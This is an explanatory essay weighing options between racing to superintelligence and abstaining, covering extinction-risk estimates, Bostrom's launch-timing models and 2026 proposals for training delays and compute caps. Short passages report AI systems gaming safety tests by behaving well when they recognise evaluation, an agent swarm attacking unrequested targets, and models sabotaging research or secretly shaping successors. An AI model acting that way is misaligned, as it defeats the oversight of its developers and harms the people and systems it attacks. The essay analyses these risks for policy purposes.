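# Options between racing ahead and abstaining entirely from advanced AI

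## The objection that no choice is free of risk

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at it. Several companies are trying to build both. Critics fear that a superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone, and some want governments to forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Enthusiasts expect advanced AI to bring cures for most diseases, great wealth and protection against other dangers, and want to build it as fast as possible.

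There are many options between a race and a ban. Developers could delay the launch of a superintelligence, slow the work that leads up to it, or go past a given level of capability only after showing that their safeguards work. Governments could agree on a common pace. Companies could build narrow AI, which does one kind of task such as predicting the shapes of proteins, or give new capabilities to defenders before anyone else. Governments could also make nuclear war and pandemics less likely by ordinary means.

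Defenders of speed have an argument that seems to make all of this beside the point. Giving up advanced AI, they say, is not safe either. This is the no-zero-risk objection, and it has five steps:

1. If nobody builds advanced AI, the other ways in which humanity could die out remain.
2. Advanced AI that works as intended could remove most of those dangers.
3. Building it carries some risk of catastrophe.
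4. That risk may be smaller than the danger that would otherwise remain.
5. So the riskiness of advanced AI is not, taken alone, a reason to abstain from it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest recent statement of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He describes the choice as one "between different risky trajectories". Without superintelligence, 170,000 people will continue to die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity will remain exposed to an extinction risk that he expects to rise as other powerful technologies arrive. Developing superintelligence would bring new dangers from AI itself, but also a chance of removing the existing ones.

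Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because a player who puts the revolver down is safe. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of death but, if it goes well, gives the patient many more years in better health. The decision depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much the extra years matter, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

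The heart patient is a good analogy for the individuals alive today. Bostrom adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and each of them will die, most within a few decades. Humanity as a species has no such prognosis, because new people replace those who die, and only the much rarer events that could kill everyone threaten it. Bostrom notes that his own work from 2003 showed that even very long delays can be best from the impersonal standpoint, which includes future generations, if they lower the risk of extinction. Using the heart patient to argue about extinction therefore wrongly treats the species as if it had the prognosis of its individual members.

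### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than advanced AI, and it builds up for as long as nothing reduces it. Transition risk is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) calls these state risk and step risk, Bostrom's older names for them. McAleese argues that the chance of a large asteroid strike or a nuclear war accumulates each year, while the danger from the first superintelligence rises sharply and then stops growing, because by then either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent further ones.

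With a yearly background risk *h* and a transition risk *p*, the fourth step of the objection becomes a small inequality. Over *T* years of abstaining, the chance of extinction is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. If a successful superintelligence removes the background risk at once, building it now is safer than abstaining for *T* years whenever

*p* < 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

The right-hand side approaches 1 as *T* grows, so the objection always succeeds against abstaining *forever*. How long it takes for the two sides to become equal depends on the risks assumed. With a transition risk of 10% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, it takes about 105 years. McAleese adds up figures for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage and gets only about 0.003% a year, which puts the break-even point some 3,500 years away.

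He acknowledges that his sum leaves out the larger part of the problem. Other future technologies, such as engineered viruses or advanced nanotechnology, could also cause spikes in risk, and he estimates their combined risk at about 8% over a century. Spreading that risk evenly, which is crude, moves the break-even point to roughly 120 years. These risks also give defenders of speed their best argument about timing. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may have to survive only that dangerous transition, instead of first surviving the others without its help. McAleese replies that developing AI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe.

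The inequality compares building now with never building. For anyone who can wait a year, the question is whether a year of safety research would reduce the transition risk by more than the background risk added during that year. McAleese guesses that the transition risk would have been about 50% for a superintelligence launched in 2022, and that each year of research lowers it by about one percentage point. On those guesses, the reduction from waiting a year is about 300 times the added risk from nuclear war, asteroids and similar hazards, and around twelve times the added risk from dangerous new technologies. He calls both numbers very uncertain. If research reduced the transition risk at a tenth of the rate he assumes, the reduction would only slightly exceed the added risk from new technologies.

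### Estimates by cause, and how little supports them

Two sets of estimates dominate this discussion. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major cause over the next hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It paid them both to forecast well and to persuade each other. The tournament's figures are medians. Rose Hadshar and the institute have presented much of the material below side by side.

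| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Domain experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% |
| All causes | about 17% | 1% | 6% | 9% |

The columns measure different things. Ord's existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The dangers people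 usually name when they call abstention unsafe are mostly dangers of catastrophe. Ord (2024) says in *The Precipice Revisited* that no known scientific pathway leads from a nuclear war with present arsenals to human extinction.

The AI row also does not strictly measure transition risk. Ord's 10% and the tournament's figures both allow for the possibility that no such system arrives this century, and Ord's also assumes that people put serious effort into safety. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% raised it to 1% if general AI exists by 2070, and to 3% by 2200. Using the table's numbers directly in the inequality would therefore make AI look safer than the forecasters think it is.

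These estimates deserve little weight. Ord asks readers to take his figures as orders of magnitude and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), found even that margin surprisingly narrow for the subject. Aird (2020) also compiled a database of other people's estimates, which vary widely. James Fodor, replying to Ord, put extinction from engineered pandemics over the coming century at 0.0002%, some sixteen thousand times below Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. The entries are not independent, since many of the estimators had read or talked to one another. One of the estimators, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, said of his own figure, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

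The tournament was a serious attempt to do better, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers scored the long-range answers by how well participants predicted one another's views. Superforecasters who did well at this gave lower estimates (0.088% for AI extinction), but that may only show that they know how other superforecasters think. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds. Readers raised further doubts in the comments on that announcement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, against 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's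 participants to be less prone to this, which is plausible, but offered no test.

Later work has not settled which group to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, confirms that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. In a 2024 update, Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen and climate risk has fallen since his book, but he gives no new numbers for either.

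So the first three steps of the objection hold on almost any view, but the fourth is a guess. On these figures, the transition risk is above or below a century of background risk depending on whose medians a reader uses.

### What the objection leaves out

Even if the fourth step is true, it follows only that the danger of AI does not by itself justify abstaining. To conclude that AI should be built as fast as possible, defenders of speed must also assume that racing and abstaining are the only options and that only general AI can lower the other risks. They rarely state these two premises.

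Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, but then says that in reality people may face a question of timing. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving fast and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Similarly, a heart patient who can wait for a better surgeon has more than two options, and a real patient would also ask about drugs.

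People who reject these premises can try to change the speed or conditions of development. They accept that superintelligence may be worth having but try to lower *p* before anyone takes the risk. They can do this through waiting periods, international agreements, and requirements that developers prove their safeguards before going further. Background risk builds up in the meantime, however, and a pause may create an overhang, in which computing power and ideas accumulate and allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. McAleese worries in particular that cheap hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some too small to afford a safety team.

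Another approach is to build a different kind of AI. If the benefits that matter come from specific abilities, developers might supply them without building a general system that could take control of anything. Ord's update gives the example of protein structures. Researchers had worked out about 50,000 when he wrote his book, and AlphaFold, a narrow system from DeepMind, has since predicted 200 million. He also suggested that governments might outlaw advanced AI agents, which pursue goals by taking their own actions, and still allow powerful AI that is not an agent. That looked easier in early 2024 than it does now, because companies have since turned their language models into agents on a large scale.

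Another option is to reduce the other risks directly, without AI. This lowers *h*, which makes abstaining or waiting less dangerous. McAleese writes that reducing other risks might let humanity delay superintelligence safely if safety research needed more time. Cleaner indoor air, screening of synthetic DNA orders and food stockpiles for failed harvests don't require superintelligence, and some of them need hardly any new technology.

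I would not want to overstate this reply, and the premise that only general AI can help is not simply false.

 

Two of the largest non-AI entries in Ord's list are "unforeseen" risks from human activity, at about 1 in 30, and a mixed group of others such as nanotechnology and lasting tyranny, at about 1 in 50. Nobody can build a safeguard against a danger that nobody has thought of, but a superintelligence that works as intended would help against such dangers. This is the strongest remaining argument for moving quickly, though it relies on the estimates with the least evidence behind them.

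### Risk-risk tradeoffs and the risk-superior option

Regulators faced this kind of problem long before AI. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied cases in which a measure against one danger creates or worsens another. For example, chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. Graham and Wiener call the danger a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the danger it creates or worsens the "countervailing risk", and they ask regulators to weigh the two together.

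They also ask who bears each risk. With a long delay, people who are old or sick today would die of conditions that a superintelligence might have cured. A rushed launch puts the heaviest potential loss on the young, who have the most years ahead of them, and on everyone not yet born. Adding up probabilities of extinction doesn't show this difference.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general argument against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against any possible serious harm even when the evidence is speculative. Because regulation can also cause harm, he argued, the principle forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. People miss this because they look at only some of the risks. The argument that nobody may build AI because it might kill everyone has the same form as the argument that nobody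 may refuse to build it because it might stop a pandemic that might kill everyone.

Sunstein's argument helps the no-zero-risk objection less than it seems to. It defeats any case that rests on precaution alone, whether for a ban or for a race. He also defended a narrower principle of special care against catastrophic harms, provided that governments count the costs and dangers of that care.

Graham and Wiener suggest looking for a "risk-superior" option, one that lowers the target risk and the countervailing risk together. Here, that means an option that lowers both the transition risk and the background risk. By a looser standard, an option also qualifies if it lowers one without raising the other, and most real proposals will meet only this looser standard.

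Clean air comes close to the strict standard. Ord points out that better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against both natural and engineered pathogens, require little from the public and don't help attackers. They would therefore also reduce the harm AI could do by helping someone make a virus. McAleese uses a different test and reaches a similar list. He recommends "robustly positive" actions, those very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios, including safety research and work on other extinction risks.

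He does not include slowing AI down on that list, because a slowdown could create an overhang or leave humanity exposed to other dangerous technologies for longer. Whether delay is worth these risks depends on how quickly safety research lowers the transition risk in the meantime.

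## Waiting for a safer launch: Bostrom's timing model

The mildest alternative to racing or abstaining is to launch superintelligence later, once safety research has made it less dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to work out how much later. He builds a series of models, each adding something the previous one left out. In all of them he counts only the interests of people alive today.

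### Launching now or never

The first model allows two choices, an immediate launch or none at all. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, roughly a global life expectancy of 73 less a median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy whenever

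(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold is 97% because the model assumes superintelligence would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good. The model also counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In his later models, Bostrom discounts the future at 3% a year, which makes the 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 worth about 18. The threshold then drops to about 44%, a figure he doesn't state but that follows from his formulas. When readers objected to the 97%, he answered that he had never meant to call such a risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below the threshold, and it leaves out much else that matters.

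### Letting the risk fall

The second model drops the choice between now and never. Safety research now lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 1 in 40 a year until the launch. The best date balances the two. Bostrom then adds the 3% discount rate, a life after launch that is twice as good as life today, and a moderate aversion to gambling with one's remaining years. These are the best delays for a few of his cases, with each column adding one assumption to the column before:

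| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | Discounting at 3% | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
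| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, an early launch is best when safety research progresses either very quickly or very slowly. If research halves the risk every year, a few years of waiting are enough. If it barely reduces the risk, waiting gains little and people die in the meantime. The longest delays are best when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but meaningfully.

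Bostrom concludes that the added assumptions change the best launch date but not the basic result. That is fair where the risk falls by 10% a year or more, but much less fair where progress is slow. In the fifth row, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years when he adds discounting, then back to nothing when he adds a better life. Nobody knows which row matches the real world. One entry in his simplest table also looks like a mistake. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but his formula gives about 31.

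The risk on the best launch date can still be very large. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the formula gives a launch date about nine years away, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%.

### Moving fast, then pausing

So far the model assumes that research progresses steadily and that a launch is possible at any time. Bostrom next separates the period before general AI exists from any deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, back at its earlier pace for several years, and then very slow.

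Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years at the point where each month of delay improves safety the most. If the decision-maker can also change the speed of the first period, it is often best to shorten it and reach the windfall sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to hurry depends on the windfall, for which Bostrom gives a plausible explanation but no measurements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an exact condition for choosing between an early pause and a late one. Pausing late can make safety research more productive because stronger models are available, and the resulting knowledge has less time to go out of date. But waiting for those gains leaves people unprotected against earlier hazards. Bostrom's main version places all the danger from AI at the launch, so an early pause has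 no earlier hazards to protect anyone from. He also considers the possibility that systems just short of general AI make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the means to make biological weapons. This shortens the best pause, though only modestly when he doubles the death rate. The comparison in *Risk Ceilings* ignores the possibility that safety research also speeds up AI capabilities.

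### Launching on the evidence of tests

In Bostrom's last model, unlike those above, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. When general AI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with risk *r* fails the test with probability *r*, and the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the seven starting risks after each result.

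At the first test, the average risk across the seven cases is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers that estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. One result is therefore informative, but even several passes can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom likewise notes that the tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at ranking the rest.

The best policy is then to adjust the launch date as test results come in rather than fix it in advance. A run of passed tests brings the launch forward, usually to within a year or two of the system's completion, and repeated failures delay it. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

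Another weakness of his tests is the assumption that a dangerous system fails in proportion to its danger. A system that recognises a test might behave well until its release. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that evidence of such awareness in current systems is growing, including in research by the AI company Anthropic. If he is right, passing a test would be weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

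### A rule for when to stop waiting

All these results depend on how much is lost with each year of delay. This is easiest to see by starting with a model that includes only extinction risk. Bostrom cites one by Binder (2021), which weighs background risk against transition risk.

Let *P* be the transition risk, which falls at a rate *g* a year from its present value *P*₀, and let *m* be the yearly background risk of extinction. Suppose that a successful launch ends the background risk. If the launch comes after *t* years, humanity survives with probability

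*S*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*gt*)).

Waiting slightly longer does two things. It lowers the risk of the launch at a rate of *gP* a year. It also exposes humanity to the background risk *m*, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *m*(1 − *P*). Waiting helps as long as *gP* is larger than *m*(1 − *P*). The two are equal, and survival is most likely, when

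*P* = *m* / (*m* + *g*).

Humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. Because the rule sets a level of risk instead of a date, recalculating every year does not postpone the launch.

In Binder's own example, the transition risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, so the threshold is about 1%. The delays and total risks below are new calculations, not figures from the papers. A transition risk of 10% takes about 23 years to fall to 1%. The total risk of extinction is then about 3.3%, mostly from the background risk during the wait, compared with 10% for launching now. If the transition risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 9.1%, and the best delay is a little under ten years, which lowers the total risk only from 10% to 9.95%. The value of a delay therefore depends largely on how much research during it reduces the transition risk.

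Binder points out that if a government applies the rule to its own survival, safety research could lead it to launch far too early for everyone else. Suppose a state puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. Its threshold is then about 9%, nine times the level that is best for humanity. Research that lowered the risk from 20% to 8% could trigger a launch that would not otherwise have happened.

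### Which deaths set the price of delay

Bostrom uses the same reasoning with a different cost. He replaces the background risk of extinction with each person's yearly chance of dying of anything, *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch, which falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Expected life is then longest when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*).

With *g* at 10% this comes to about 19%. A 10% risk is already below it, so the best moment to launch is now.

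The two rules differ only in the cost of waiting. In this example a year of research lowers the transition risk by about one percentage point. If only extinction counts, the same year costs about a tenth of a point. If every death counts, it costs more than two points. The same arithmetic gives these results for other cases:

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, counting only extinction | Total extinction risk with that delay | Best delay, counting all deaths |
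|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 23 years | 3.3% | none |
| 10% | 1% | 9.5 years | 9.95% | none |
| 50% | 10% | 39 years | 4.8% | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | 170 years | 23% | none |

The dispute is therefore over whether a decision to delay should take account of deaths from ageing and disease or only of extinction. During the 23-year wait in the first row, 44% of the people now alive would die at the death rate Bostrom uses, and their average remaining life would fall from 1,260 years to about 795. Someone who cares only about extinction sees no loss to humanity in this, while someone who counts only existing people sees an enormous loss and gives extinction no extra weight for cutting off future generations.

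Few people hold either view in its pure form, and mixing the two can quickly change the answer. Suppose humanity's survival has some value beyond the lives of the people now alive. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, waiting becomes better once that extra value exceeds about 1.3 times the value of giving everyone alive their 1,400 years. Someone who cares at all about the many generations that might follow could easily value survival that highly.

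Bostrom's own estimate of current deaths also weakens the case for launching at once. The model's constant 2.5% yearly death rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die in old age. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population, which is less than a third of the model's rate. The harm from waiting one more year depends on how many people die in that year. With the real rate, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, and a 10% risk then justifies a wait of about four years, even for someone who counts only existing people. Over several decades the correction reverses, because the people now alive would grow old and die faster than the model assumes.

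An average also hides the conflict between old and young. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing, in extra risk of death, by waiting a few years, because their death rate is already as low as the one superintelligence is supposed to give everyone.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes up the same question, asking how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his simple model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

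The best policy is to run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is ten. In the United States today that value is about six, because people's choices imply that a year of life is worth $250,000 and they consume about $40,000 a year. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so the value rises towards ten. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them.

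Jones's results vary widely across standard economic assumptions. If running the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, after accepting a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all.

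The exception is AI that lengthens lives. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does, and Jones notes that it is measured "in the same units" as the loss from extinction. In an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. So Jones's models support caution if AI mainly brings wealth, but they support a large gamble, as Bostrom's does, if AI brings much longer lives. Neither Jones nor Bostrom has the medical evidence to settle whether it would.

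Jones's simple model has no safety research, so waiting never makes the AI less dangerous. Houlden's (2024) extension for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, considers what happens when a pause improves safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code for the pause results had contained an error that made it miss the best overall choice. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases, which reverses the earlier advice for those cases.

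### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström finds the restriction to living people out of character for Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future matter greatly. He also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want haste for their parents' sake. This too covers only people now alive, and the calculation leaves out a person's wish that humanity continue after them.

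Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. This objection would stand even if every number in the tables were right, because a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike a patient choosing whether to have a bypass operation.

Bostrom's defence is that he never claimed to settle what should happen. He opens the version he posted on an online forum by warning that other important factors would need to be considered, and adds that his planned analysis of extinction risk "might never get done". In the paper, he disclaims any particular policy. In replies to readers, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one, so its consequences are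 worth knowing. Häggström expected an answer like this and calls it a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge seems partly fair. The paper's title limits the analysis to existing people and Bostrom repeats this in the text, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that it fits only the existing-people view.

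One forum reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of catastrophe can also represent the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected outcomes match. He added that a lottery with certain victims produces very unequal results, which some people count as a harm in itself. In these replies he did not explain why someone who cares about the future should prefer the chance of killing everyone.

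Other readers complained that the paper ignores other routes to a longer life. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and some people hope that cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death, could preserve them until a cure exists. The complaint about medicine is not quite right. Bostrom works through a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. In that case, about as many people would die during a 50-year delay as would now die during a delay of under ten years. But he never gives the probability of such a breakthrough, and his conclusion depends heavily on it. He told readers that progress against ageing has been slow so far, that few people have ever signed up for cryonics, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he saw as another reason to pause late.

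### Who could wait

Bostrom's models assume that one decision-maker can set the launch date. He writes that in practice nobody fully controls it, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, because this requires no new regulator and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that this lead would be only a few months. One company could therefore manage the shortest pauses in his tables, and perhaps benefit from the first weeks of the windfall if there is one. A four-year delay would require governments to hold back every serious competitor, and a 23-year delay would require them to do so through several changes of leadership.

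## Slowing development: waiting periods and training delays

In Bostrom's models, the delay comes when a superintelligence is almost ready to launch. Developers can also slow down earlier in development. In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies publicly called for this, and Anthropic began to try it on a small scale.

The first call came in July from employees of the leading companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop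 the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democracies to coordinate on standards and pace, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

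Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a safety windfall, and Amodei has no measurement of its size either.

The evidence is better for his claim about speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI likely responsible for around 80% of the speed-up, and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

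### What Anthropic did and what Amodei proposed

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law and described steps that Anthropic was taking without one. Three of these measures concern speed:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.
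- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment.
- By law, every frontier developer would observe a similar waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

Another part of the proposed law would let the government block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities.

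No security incident prompted Anthropic's training delay, according to Avery Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Axios, 2026). Amodei wants the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). He will extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy him. Smaller-scale research continues, and according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

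Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and it counts more against stopping alone than against stopping by agreement. His critics dispute the third most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Eli Lifland says he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

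### How a waiting period and a compute cap work

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. It can accelerate because each new model speeds up the research that produces the next one. A waiting period delays the use of a finished model in that research.

Work does not stop during the wait. Researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If a new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, a waiting period of length *L* costs

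*L* × (1 − 1/*r*),

provided that the next model takes longer than *L* to build. With *r* at 1.5, a 60-day wait costs 20 days per generation of models. With *r* at 1.05 it costs about three days. The rule therefore costs little if AI contributes little to AI research, and more if it contributes a lot.

A cap on compute, the computing power a company may use for research, acts on a different part of the process. It limits how many experiments and training runs researchers can use to test ideas, whichever model is helping them. To illustrate the difference, suppose the next model takes six months to build, each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and a compute cap makes all research a fifth slower. The table shows how many months each successive model takes to build.

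| Model | No restriction | Two-month waiting period | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Second | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Third | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Sixth | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All six | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.5 |

The cap increases the time for every model by a quarter, so most of the delay comes early, when models are weakest. The waiting period adds no time for the first model but increases the time for the sixth by more than half.

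AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reaches the same contrast with a much more detailed model. It compares two strict rules. The first requires companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The second lets them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Compared with the first rule, the second allows faster progress at low capability levels and slows it more at high levels. The group cares most about slowing the later stage, because the risk is greater then and stronger models can help with safety research. Older models are also less able to sabotage the research or secretly shape their successors to share their aims.

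An advantage of compute caps is that an auditor can count computing power more easily than decide whether a model "assisted" a piece of research. Researchers disagree about how much caps slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model's central assumption, which the paper calls contestable, is that AI cannot keep improving through better software alone. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 technical improvements behind two leading models and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress much.

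### How much time the measures buy

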